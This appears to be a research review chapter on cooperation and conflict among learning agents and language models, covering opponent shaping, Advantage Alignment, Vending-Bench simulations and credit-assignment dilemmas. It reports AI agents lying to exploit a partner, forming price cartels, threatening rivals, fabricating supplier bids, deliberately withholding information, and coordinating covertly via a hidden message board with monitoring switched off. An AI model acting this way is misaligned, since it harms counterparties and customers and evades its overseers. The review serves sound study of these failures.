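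### A small model that exploits a larger one

Greedy agents earn little from each other, so Piche and colleagues also tested what they would learn when playing a more cooperative partner. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, whose weights stayed fixed. Averaged over three runs, the small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

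Some of the gain came from false statements. When GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the small model held scissors, the small model sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. If GPT-OSS-120B then claimed no coins, the small model got ten instead of five, so it gained 5 points and GPT-OSS-120B lost 50.

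The agents trained in self-play had been honest about their hands because lying gains nothing against a partner that will claim every coin anyway. Lying becomes useful when the partner adjusts its claim to what it is told. Nobody instructed the small model to lie, and its reward depended only on its own points.

GPT-OSS-120B ran at its lowest reasoning effort setting. In the conversation that the researchers examined, it reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its opponent might be deceiving it. More reasoning might have exposed the false claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, produced the same pattern after about 150 training steps. These tests show that widely available models can be too trusting towards an agent trained specifically against them, but not that such models become greedy themselves.

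### Training that keeps reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then replaced ordinary GRPO with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that makes an agent's treatment of its partner depend on how the game has gone so far. The table gives average points per round. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy agents are fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, they are trained models. The greedy agents are naive learners, and the cooperative agents were rewarded for the sum of both players' points.

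| Pair of agents | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperative agents | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

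Agents trained on summed points score highest when paired with each other, earning almost the full 50 in Trust-and-Split, but a greedy partner takes most of the gain from them. Compared with these agents, those trained with Advantage Alignment score about 8 points per round less with each other and about 9 more against a greedy partner. They also take some advantage of partners that cooperate unconditionally, so they are reciprocal but not especially fair.

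A greedy agent earns only 30 against an Advantage Alignment agent, which gives it a reason to change. To test this, the researchers froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new naive learners against them. On average over eight runs, the new learners could not exploit the frozen agents as the earlier learner had exploited GPT-OSS-120B, and they began to cooperate. In a sample game, the Advantage Alignment agent claimed coins greedily after its partner did, then cooperated again once its partner cooperated.

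Instructions alone were less effective. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game. The model roughly followed this strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, but it failed to cooperate reliably in the two splitting games, where it had to work out from claims and messages whether its partner had cooperated.

Training also failed in some cases. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The average of 41.6 therefore combines two outcomes. If those two runs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Two runs of Split No-Comm also stayed at the greedy level, and one run of the prisoner's dilemma became unstable. In the failed runs, the probabilities used for learning no longer matched those the model had used to write its answers. The updates became less accurate, and the model increasingly ignored the required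 answer format.

The method has so far succeeded only with models from the Qwen-2.5 family. The researchers used the same settings to train Olmo3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model's output became malformed.

If the extra term has a weight of zero, the method is ordinary GRPO, which produces greedy agents. If the weight is too large, agents can increase the term by doing badly, because it multiplies their own past results by their partner's current ones, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. Removing the store of earlier opponents returned results in Split No-Comm to the greedy level, and removing the comparison between games with the same starting conditions did the same in Trust-and-Split.

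It is also unclear how well these agents would cooperate with unfamiliar agents. In the main comparisons, Advantage Alignment agents were paired with each other only if they came from the same training run. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing programs coordinated poorly with programs from other runs. The study that made the Advantage Alignment comparisons is also not an independent check on the method, since three of its authors helped develop it.

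### One language model steering another

Advantage Alignment uses the partner's rewards during training. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, asked whether a language model could influence another model's learning through play alone. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the approach of M-FOS and Shaper to language models. The model being influenced, called the naive learner, updates its weights after every 20-round episode, and the shaping model updates its own after five episodes. ShapeLLM replaces Shaper's network memory with a running count, in the prompt, of how many rounds have ended in each combination of moves. Both players were copies of a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter.

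| Game | Two naive learners | Shaping model and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner earned a tenth of what it could have earned by always defecting. The shaping model sharply reduced its own cooperation, then held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually withdrew it. Learners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time did about equally badly. Starting out more cooperative did not protect them, and the most cooperative learners lost slightly more.

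The technique is not inherently tied to cooperation. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, the shaping model won nearly every round.

In Stag Hunt, the same technique helped both players. Each does best if both hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safer if the other might not join in. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. With a shaping model present, both players consistently learned to hunt stag, and their payoffs tripled. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaping model's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned more from mutual cooperation than from exploiting its partner. The naive learner, whose own payoffs had not changed, then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 per round instead of 1.

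As with Shaper, the partner suffers or benefits depending on which earns the steering model more. So far, the evidence covers only one small model, playing games with two moves and no conversation. A model whose weights stay fixed while people use it cannot be steered in this way, but Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that a company may later train its model on records of such encounters.

### Does learning to reason have the same effect?

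Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Much of this training rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so it need not involve conflict with another agent. It could still reduce cooperation if a model that calculates more carefully also identifies more often when defection would benefit it.

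Researchers have tested this in the *public goods game*, a social dilemma for several players. Each player decides how many of its points to put into a common pot, which is then multiplied and divided equally among the players. If four players share a pot that doubles, each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player. Each player therefore does better by keeping its points, but all four would double their points if everyone contributed everything.

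*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in this and several related games. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less likely to punish those who didn't. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less overall. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found a similar difference in a game where agents could also pay to reward or punish each other. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while OpenAI's o1 reasoning models struggled to cooperate.

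Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but neither isolates reinforcement learning as the cause, because reasoning models and conventional ones usually differ in other parts of their training too. Li and Shirado also reduced cooperation in GPT-4o, a conventional model, by prompting it to reason step by step, without any new training. At least part of the effect must therefore come from the reasoning itself.

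Reasoning training also doesn't always produce a selfish player. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, cooperated too readily in Trust-and-Split, although it was using little of its reasoning. Both public goods studies also tested models that have since been replaced.

### Newer models in a simulated market

Newer models have faced conflicts of interest in simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in business. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model receives $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year by finding suppliers, negotiating with them by email and setting prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to one another. Both simulations test commercially available models with simulated customers and suppliers.

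Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 linked behaviour in this test to training in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents. The preceding model, Opus 4.7, had received this training, but Anthropic found that it had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but worse at running a simulated business in Vending-Bench 2. At the highest reasoning effort, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the decline to weaker negotiation and greater susceptibility to scams. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It was easier to exploit, much like the cooperative agents in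 Trust-and-Split when they met greedy ones.

Part of the decline may simply be due to limited working memory. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory more often and had to replace details with summaries. At a lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 earned $5,787, still less than the $7,971 that Opus 4.7 earned at that setting.

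In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson goes too far in writing that Claude's illegal cartels disappeared, along with its lying, once Anthropic removed the training. Anthropic's passage does not mention cartels, and it discusses Vending-Bench 2, where the model has no competitors to collude with. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 of the kind it had seen in earlier models, but the model still fixed prices with its rivals, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it raised its main drink prices by about 34% under such an agreement, and it also threatened rivals with a price war if they broke one.

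The episode is suggestive but not a controlled experiment. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in more than this training, and Anthropic has not published a comparison of two models that differ only in that training. Andon Labs had also seen cartels and deception in Opus 4.6 and in Claude Mythos Preview, whose training Anthropic's account does not discuss. Anthropic itself says that the training "contributed" to the behaviour.

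Price-fixing also complicates the question of whether training makes models less cooperative, because members of a cartel cooperate with each other at their customers' expense, as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs did. Training that rewards an agent for its own gain can produce both greedy play in Trust-and-Split and cartels in the Arena, depending on what the other agents make profitable.

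### What later models did

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, returned to some of the earlier behaviour. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a pricing agreement as market stabilisation.

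Results for other models followed in August and September. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5 made a record average of $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

| Model | Dealings with rival agents | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Formed price cartels | Lied about paying refunds |
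| Opus 4.8 | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other business simulations | None found of the earlier kind |
| Fable 5 | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the same simulations | Invented a competing offer to press a supplier |
| Opus 5 | Broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi | Fabricated supplier bids |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Did not collude | All three deceived suppliers |

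Collusion shows no steady trend from one model to the next, and the numbers of runs are small. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games without colluding, so collusion is not necessary to do well there. Deception of suppliers is more persistent. In September, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

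Andon Labs tested finished models, so we can't tell from these results how much of the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. We also don't know how far it would carry over to real businesses. The models often recognise that they are in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they sometimes use this to justify their behaviour. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave ethical reasons for refusing. A model that refuses mainly because it expects a penalty may stop refusing when it doesn't expect one.

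Some training appears to make models cooperate more with each other, including in unwanted ways. Anderson describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently set up a hidden message board and worked together on an attack against the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes one important cause was training agents to work as assistants under a coordinating agent, which made them more willing to defer to other agents. The company had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weakened refusals. Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, but Anderson could not confirm that they had received similar training.

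## Why can systems that share a goal still fail to cooperate?

Most of the agents described so far had separate rewards, so we would expect some conflict between them. But agents that share the goal of having their group do well can also fail to cooperate when each one gives extra weight to its *own contribution*, the part of the group's result credited to it.

### A dilemma between agents that want the same total

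Suppose that two agents are building a piece of software, and both want the total output, G, to be high. Each can do one of two things:

- *Work alone*, which adds 3 to the total and 3 to its own contribution.
- *Help*, which adds 5 to the total, all of it to the partner's contribution. The agent might fix a fault that was holding up its partner's feature, which the partner then delivers under its own name.

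Each agent values the outcome at G + k × (its own contribution), where G is the total and k is the extra weight the agent gives to its own contribution. If both help, the total is 10 and each gets credit for 5. If both work alone, the total is 6 and each gets credit for 3. If only one helps, the total is 8 and the other agent gets all the credit.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Agent 1's contribution | Value to agent 1 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
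|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | Helps | 8 | 8 | 8 + 8k | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Helps | Helps | 10 | 5 | 10 + 5k | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Works alone | Works alone | 6 | 3 | 6 + 3k | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Helps | Works alone | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When k = 0, an agent values only the total, and helping is worth 2 more to it than working alone, whatever its partner does. When k = 1, working alone is worth 1 more than helping, whatever the partner does. Two agents with k = 1 are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Both work alone and value the result at 9, although each would have valued mutual help at 15.

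An agent that switches from helping to working alone lowers the total by 2 and raises its own contribution by 3. The switch increases its reward if 3k > 2, so the dilemma begins when k, the weight on its own contribution, exceeds 2/3. More generally, if working alone adds w and helping adds a larger amount h, the threshold is (h − w)/w. If helping added only 3.3 instead of 5, a weight just over 0.1 would be enough to stop the agents from helping, but the pair's output would fall only from 6.6 to 6. A slight preference for one's own contribution can therefore prevent only help that is slightly more productive than working alone.

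A naive learner with k = 1 gradually stops helping. Reciprocity can prevent this more easily than in the standard prisoner's dilemma, because helping lowers the agent's reward by only 1, while its partner's help raises it by 7. Against tit-for-tat, always helping is the best response whenever the discount factor exceeds 1/7, compared with 2/3 in the standard game. But two naive learners may still never develop reciprocity.

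Developers sometimes set the balance between individual and team reward explicitly. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled a team of five heroes in the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average. At 0, each hero received only its own reward, and at 1, every hero received that average.

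| Team spirit | Teammate's points worth as much to a hero as 1 point of its own | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during the original training. In a second training run, the system reached the original's skill level with team spirit at 0.8. By the arithmetic above, a hero at that setting would still get more reward from earning 3 points itself than from a teammate earning 5. The heroes therefore played very well as a team in this game even though their rewards moderately favored their own points.

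### Aims that defeat themselves

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the general problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), decades before these systems existed. He distinguishes *agent-neutral* theories, which give everyone the same aims, from *agent-relative* theories, which give different people different aims. He calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone follows it successfully, each person's aims are achieved less well than if nobody had. Following a theory successfully means choosing the available act that best achieves the aims it gives you, so the bad result does not come from weakness or error.

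Agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aim, cannot be self-defeating in this way. If a group has produced the best possible outcome by that aim, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so every member has followed the theory successfully. The members may still get stuck at a worse outcome that none of them can improve alone, but this is a failure of coordination, since their shared aim gives no member a reason to depart from the best outcome.

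In the software example, "make the total as high as possible" is agent-neutral, while "make the total plus your own contribution as high as possible" is agent-relative. Two agents that follow the second instruction perfectly each achieve 9 instead of 15.

Parfit's own examples involve two parents who cannot communicate. In one, each parent can either benefit his own child or benefit the other's child somewhat more. If each does what is best for his own child, both children end up worse off. In another, each parent can either enable himself to give his own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give that parent's own child a larger one. Each parent's aim here is "that I benefit my child". Nobody else can achieve this aim for him, although others can make it easier. An agent's concern for its own contribution has the same form.

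Should an aim ever include who achieves it? Parfit thinks it would be wrong for a parent to insist on rescuing their child from danger if someone else has a better chance of succeeding. He allows that there may be some benefits a child should receive from the parent. It is hard to think of a similar reason for a software agent to care which of several agents fixes a fault.

Parfit proposes revising self-defeating theories rather than abandoning them. Where a theory defeats itself, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve everyone's aims. If some people will not, each of the others should still contribute as long as enough of them do so that the contributors do better than if nobody had contributed.

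This number can be small. Suppose there are ten agents with k = 1, and the 5 units each helper adds count equally towards the contributions of the other nine. If nobody helps, each agent values the result at 33. A single helper values it at 32, but two helpers each value it at about 34.6. Either of them would still gain 1 by returning to working alone, so its own aim gives it no reason to continue. To keep helping, it needs a rule like Parfit's or a partner that reciprocates.

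### Do these agents really share a goal?

Strictly speaking, agents with k = 1 do not have the same goal, because an outcome in which only one agent helps is worth 16 to one and 8 to the other. One could therefore object that their failure to cooperate is no surprise.

These agents are only partly rivals, however. If the credit each received were fixed, both would favor the highest total, so they disagree only about who should produce it. Each aims both to achieve the outcome and to be the one that achieves it. An agent might therefore keep a task that a more capable agent would do better, whereas it would hand the task over if its only aim were the outcome.

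When an agent works alone, the extra weight k it places on its own contribution does not show in its behaviour. Its contribution is the whole output, so it values the result at G + kG = (1 + k)G, and whatever maximises G also maximises this value. A developer who trains and tests a model only on solo tasks therefore learns nothing about k, and the training does nothing to reduce it.

The rule for assigning credit matters as much as the agents' aims. If the helper received at least 60% of the credit for the 5 units it adds, helping would never reduce its own contribution, and the dilemma would disappear at any k. But it is difficult to measure how much of a result is due to help.

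### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested language models in a simulated company where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model work together for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with a different part of a set of 100 pieces of information. It always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, all without limit or charge. Agents keep a copy of anything they send. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits.

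Each agent had instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. Sending information helped the group but left the sender's own revenue unchanged, so agents had no individual incentive either to help or to refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between instructions and individual payoffs the *instruction–utility gap*.

Preferring one's own contribution would not by itself make cooperation fail here. Sending a piece of information raises the total and takes nothing from the sender, so sending is the better choice at any value of k. An agent has reason to refuse only if it wants others to do badly or expects to get something in return for its information.

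The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. Each agent could finish two tasks every two rounds, for a total of 200, and a few more became possible as information spread.

The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one version, software made all the necessary requests, and the agents only had to send information and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204. The last column shows how much output changed from the normal version when the sender earned a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information it shared.

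| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Sending automated | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +74.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +9.6% |
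| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +190.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +20.3% |

OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the possible tasks, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. When sending was automated, o3 reached 95%, so it could make requests and submit tasks, but its output stayed low when it had to decide what to send. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed.

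Performance barely correlated with a general capability rating across the eight models (0.16), though eight are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Even in games of 30 rounds, o3 completed only about a quarter of what the program did, so a slow start doesn't fully explain its low score.

The test is less clear for o3-mini. Automating its requests cut its output from 50% to 17%, which should not have happened if it had merely been unwilling to share. In the normal version it answered 95% of requests truthfully. With automated requests it still answered 77%, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, so a low score in this version does not prove unwillingness.

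### Why did the models withhold information?

Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of the private notes that agents wrote before acting. They found that 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first, while none of the notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information deliberately, although they acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than determine it.

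One possible reason is a *competitive aim*. The agents' instructions included a board showing what each had earned, which may have encouraged them to compete. When the researchers removed the board, along with public system messages and the agents' earlier private notes, output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because they removed all three at once, we cannot tell how much of the change was due to the board.

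The bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which is evidence against strong rivalry. Even with the bonus, an agent that supplied all four pieces for another's task would earn $4,000 while the recipient earned $10,000, so an agent determined to beat that recipient would still have refused. But an agent that compared itself with the group average might have accepted, so the result does not rule out every kind of competition.

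Agents may also fail to cooperate because they *misread the situation*. In one note, o3 called a piece of information with the value 100 "a great bargaining chip", although 100 was the content of that piece, not its price, and the game had no market. An agent that expects others to share only in exchange for something has a reason to withhold information, even if it only wants to finish its own tasks. It would then be withholding information deliberately, but because of a mistaken belief about how the others behave.

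The effect of clearer instructions supports this explanation. When agents were told the best policy, which was to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once, output rose by 83% for o3 and 99% for GPT-5-mini, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Without these instructions, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had all the information. Submitting a task earns revenue for both the agent and the group, so neither selfishness nor rivalry explains this. Distrust might, because agents are penalized for submitting tasks that contain false information.

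The models' failure to cooperate may also be partly a habit from training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) points out that developers mostly train language models to follow instructions and complete tasks. This training does not explicitly measure how a single message contributes to a team's decision. A model trained this way has had much more practice at finishing its own work than at making others' work possible. This explanation is plausible, but Yadav and colleagues tested only models that had already been trained, so their results cannot show what training contributed.

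The evidence fits o3 misunderstanding the game and focusing on its own gain better than it fits o3 wanting others to fail. But neither remedy solved the problem, as o3 reached only 49% of the program's output with the bonus and 31% with the three-step instructions.

### Newer models: failing to notice

All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 240 teamwork tasks. In each task, a scripted teammate causes a problem or needs help. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone given all the facts, so a failure could not simply reflect a lack of ability.

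The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of the tests on sharing and seeking information. In these tests, a teammate knows a decisive fact but doesn't realise it matters, and the model has to get the teammate to share it. The same models passed 73% of the tests on taking initiative, in which the team needs something that nobody has asked the model to do. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, passed 30% of the information tests and 16% of the initiative tests.

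GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each helped a colleague in one initiative test and failed to in another, so a single failure may not mean that a model cares too much about its own contribution. In the first test, the model places orders for a university, and a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday, when a colleague on leave has a large order planned. Astra found the order and placed it early, which saved the team £1,677. Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. In the second test, Opus 5.5 checked a colleague's surgery list and had a patient with a latex allergy moved to the safe first slot, while Astra never opened the list.

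A closer study of six models supports a simpler explanation, that models mostly fail to help because they don't notice the need. In 88 of 91 failures, the model never noticed that anyone needed help. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of these models also took the initiative less often when they were busy, in 72% of runs on busy days compared with 92% on quiet ones. If the models had mainly wanted credit for themselves, we would expect them to notice the need more often and then ignore it.

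In conflicts, the newer models gave in too often, which is almost the opposite of o3's fault. They had to divide resources with a teammate to maximize their combined value, while the teammate pressed for a different split and threatened to walk away. The flagship models reached the best split in only 14% of runs and accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%, although the deals still achieved 95% of the best combined value on average. More reasoning made this worse, with Opus 5.5 giving in 90% of the time at its default setting and 96% at high effort.

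General capability only partly predicts how well models work together. The flagship models scored 31 points higher on average than the open-weight ones, but models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points. The agents in these tasks shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that when each agent served a different user, teams did worse than a single agent coordinating for everyone.

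### When helping reduces an agent's own reward

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) varies how much a model itself gains from the team's success, which Wu and colleagues did not do, so it more closely tests the threshold in the software example. It builds on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of *moral hazard* in teams. An effort that adds Y to the team's result and costs c is worthwhile for the team when Y > c. But a member who bears the whole cost and receives only a share α of the result gains only when αY > c.

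In Malenfant's game, a model can either earn 0.35 points by answering its own question or give up those points, plus a fee, to find out which option in another agent's case is unsafe. The partners are scripted to use the warning correctly, so helping earns the team 1 point in total. If the fee is 0.10, the model gives up 0.45 points to help. The team gains overall, but the model gains only if it receives more than 45% of the team's point. Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share over 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often three models helped when helping would lose them 0.05 points, make no difference or gain them 0.05 points.

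| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

All three models switched close to the predicted threshold. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, helped more than half the time at every setting. Across all decisions where helping lost the model points, Fable 5 helped 97.9% of the time and Opus 4.8 helped 46.3% of the time, although both could correctly say which choice earned more points. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but put the other agent's safety first. Understanding which choice earns more, pursuing it and being willing to help are therefore separate traits.

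GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals don't necessarily show that it is selfish, because the game had given it a private payoff to maximise. In the full game, Malenfant scored the agents on their joint result and used no scripted partners. Sol helped every time, and its team always succeeded. Fable 5, which had been generous with scripted partners, helped in only 26.7% of cases, and its team never succeeded.

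## Does paying every system for the group's result solve the problem?

A developer who controls several agents can reward each of them partly or wholly for the group's result, which gives it less reason to defect, or none. But each agent must still learn which of its own actions help the group, and this is harder when its reward also depends on what the others did. An agent that values the group's result can also be easily exploited by a partner that does not.

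### Fairness and regard for others

The mildest change is to add a term to the agent's reward without changing the game. The survey *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers research on social dilemmas and lists fairness and social preferences as two human-like motives that can promote cooperation in this way.

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues studied fairness with *inequity-averse* agents, which are penalized when rewards are unequal. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma loses g points for each point it is ahead of its partner and e points for each point it is behind. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 5 − 5g instead of 5, so the agent prefers mutual cooperation, which yields 3, when g is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector yields −5e, which is still worse than the 1 it gets by defecting, so the agent does not let a defector exploit it.

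Mutual defection therefore remains stable, and two learners can still end up there. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperation is the better choice only if g exceeds 0.6 + e. A dislike of being behind makes cooperation harder to reach in this game, but it can help where agents can punish each other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that when one agent gains from selfish behaviour, the others fall below the average and so have a motive to punish it.

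*Social value orientation* is a psychological term for how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs compared with their own. McKee and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents different orientations. Willis and colleagues report that McKee's team found some evidence that payoffs were more equal in populations with mixed orientations than in uniform ones.

### How much regard does cooperation need?

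In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 6 points. If one agent defects instead, it gains 2 points and lowers the total by 1. The selfishness level is the ratio of the gain to the loss, (5 − 3)/(6 − 5) = 2. The table shows what each outcome is worth to an agent at different values of α.

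| Agent's move | Partner's move | Agent's payoff | Total | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

At α = 2 the agent no longer gains by defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is stable. Since the total includes the agent's own payoff, a partner's point then counts two thirds as much as the agent's own.

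The agent starts to cooperate with a *defector* at a much lower α, when 5α exceeds 1 + 2α, or α > 1/3. As α increases, the agent therefore accepts exploitation well before it stops exploiting others. When α is between 1/3 and 2, the best reply to either move is the opposite move, as in the game of chicken. Two learners with α = 1 would therefore tend to settle into an outcome where one exploits the other, although the total of 5 is still better than the 2 from mutual defection.

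Above α = 2, two such agents cooperate. But a selfish partner can defect in every round, collecting 5 points each time while the agent gets none. Similarly, greedy language models took most of the gain when playing against models trained on the sum of both players' points.

The selfishness level varies widely between games. In a public goods game where the pot doubles, it is 0.5 for four players and 0.98 for a hundred. Apt and Schäfer find that it is infinite for price competition between firms and for the overuse of a shared resource, so no finite α is enough in those games.

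### Handing over part of the reward

Willis and colleagues object that an independent, self-interested party may have no good reason to give its agent such motives. They propose that agents commit in advance to give each other a fixed share of their rewards. The *symmetrical self-interest level* of a game is the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation is still the best choice.

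For the payoffs used here, that share is 60%. An agent that defects on a cooperator keeps 60% of its 5 points and receives 40% of the cooperator's 0, for a total of 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. If agents keep less than 60%, defecting on a cooperator earns less than cooperating. Against a defector, a cooperator receives 40% of 5 points, or 2, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting too.

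This requires the same balance of interests as α = 2, since each agent gives its partner's points two thirds the weight of its own. But a cooperator that meets a defector now receives 2 actual points instead of none. It has this protection only if its partner has also made the commitment and cannot withdraw from it. Willis and colleagues suggest enforcing such commitments through reputation and legal contracts.

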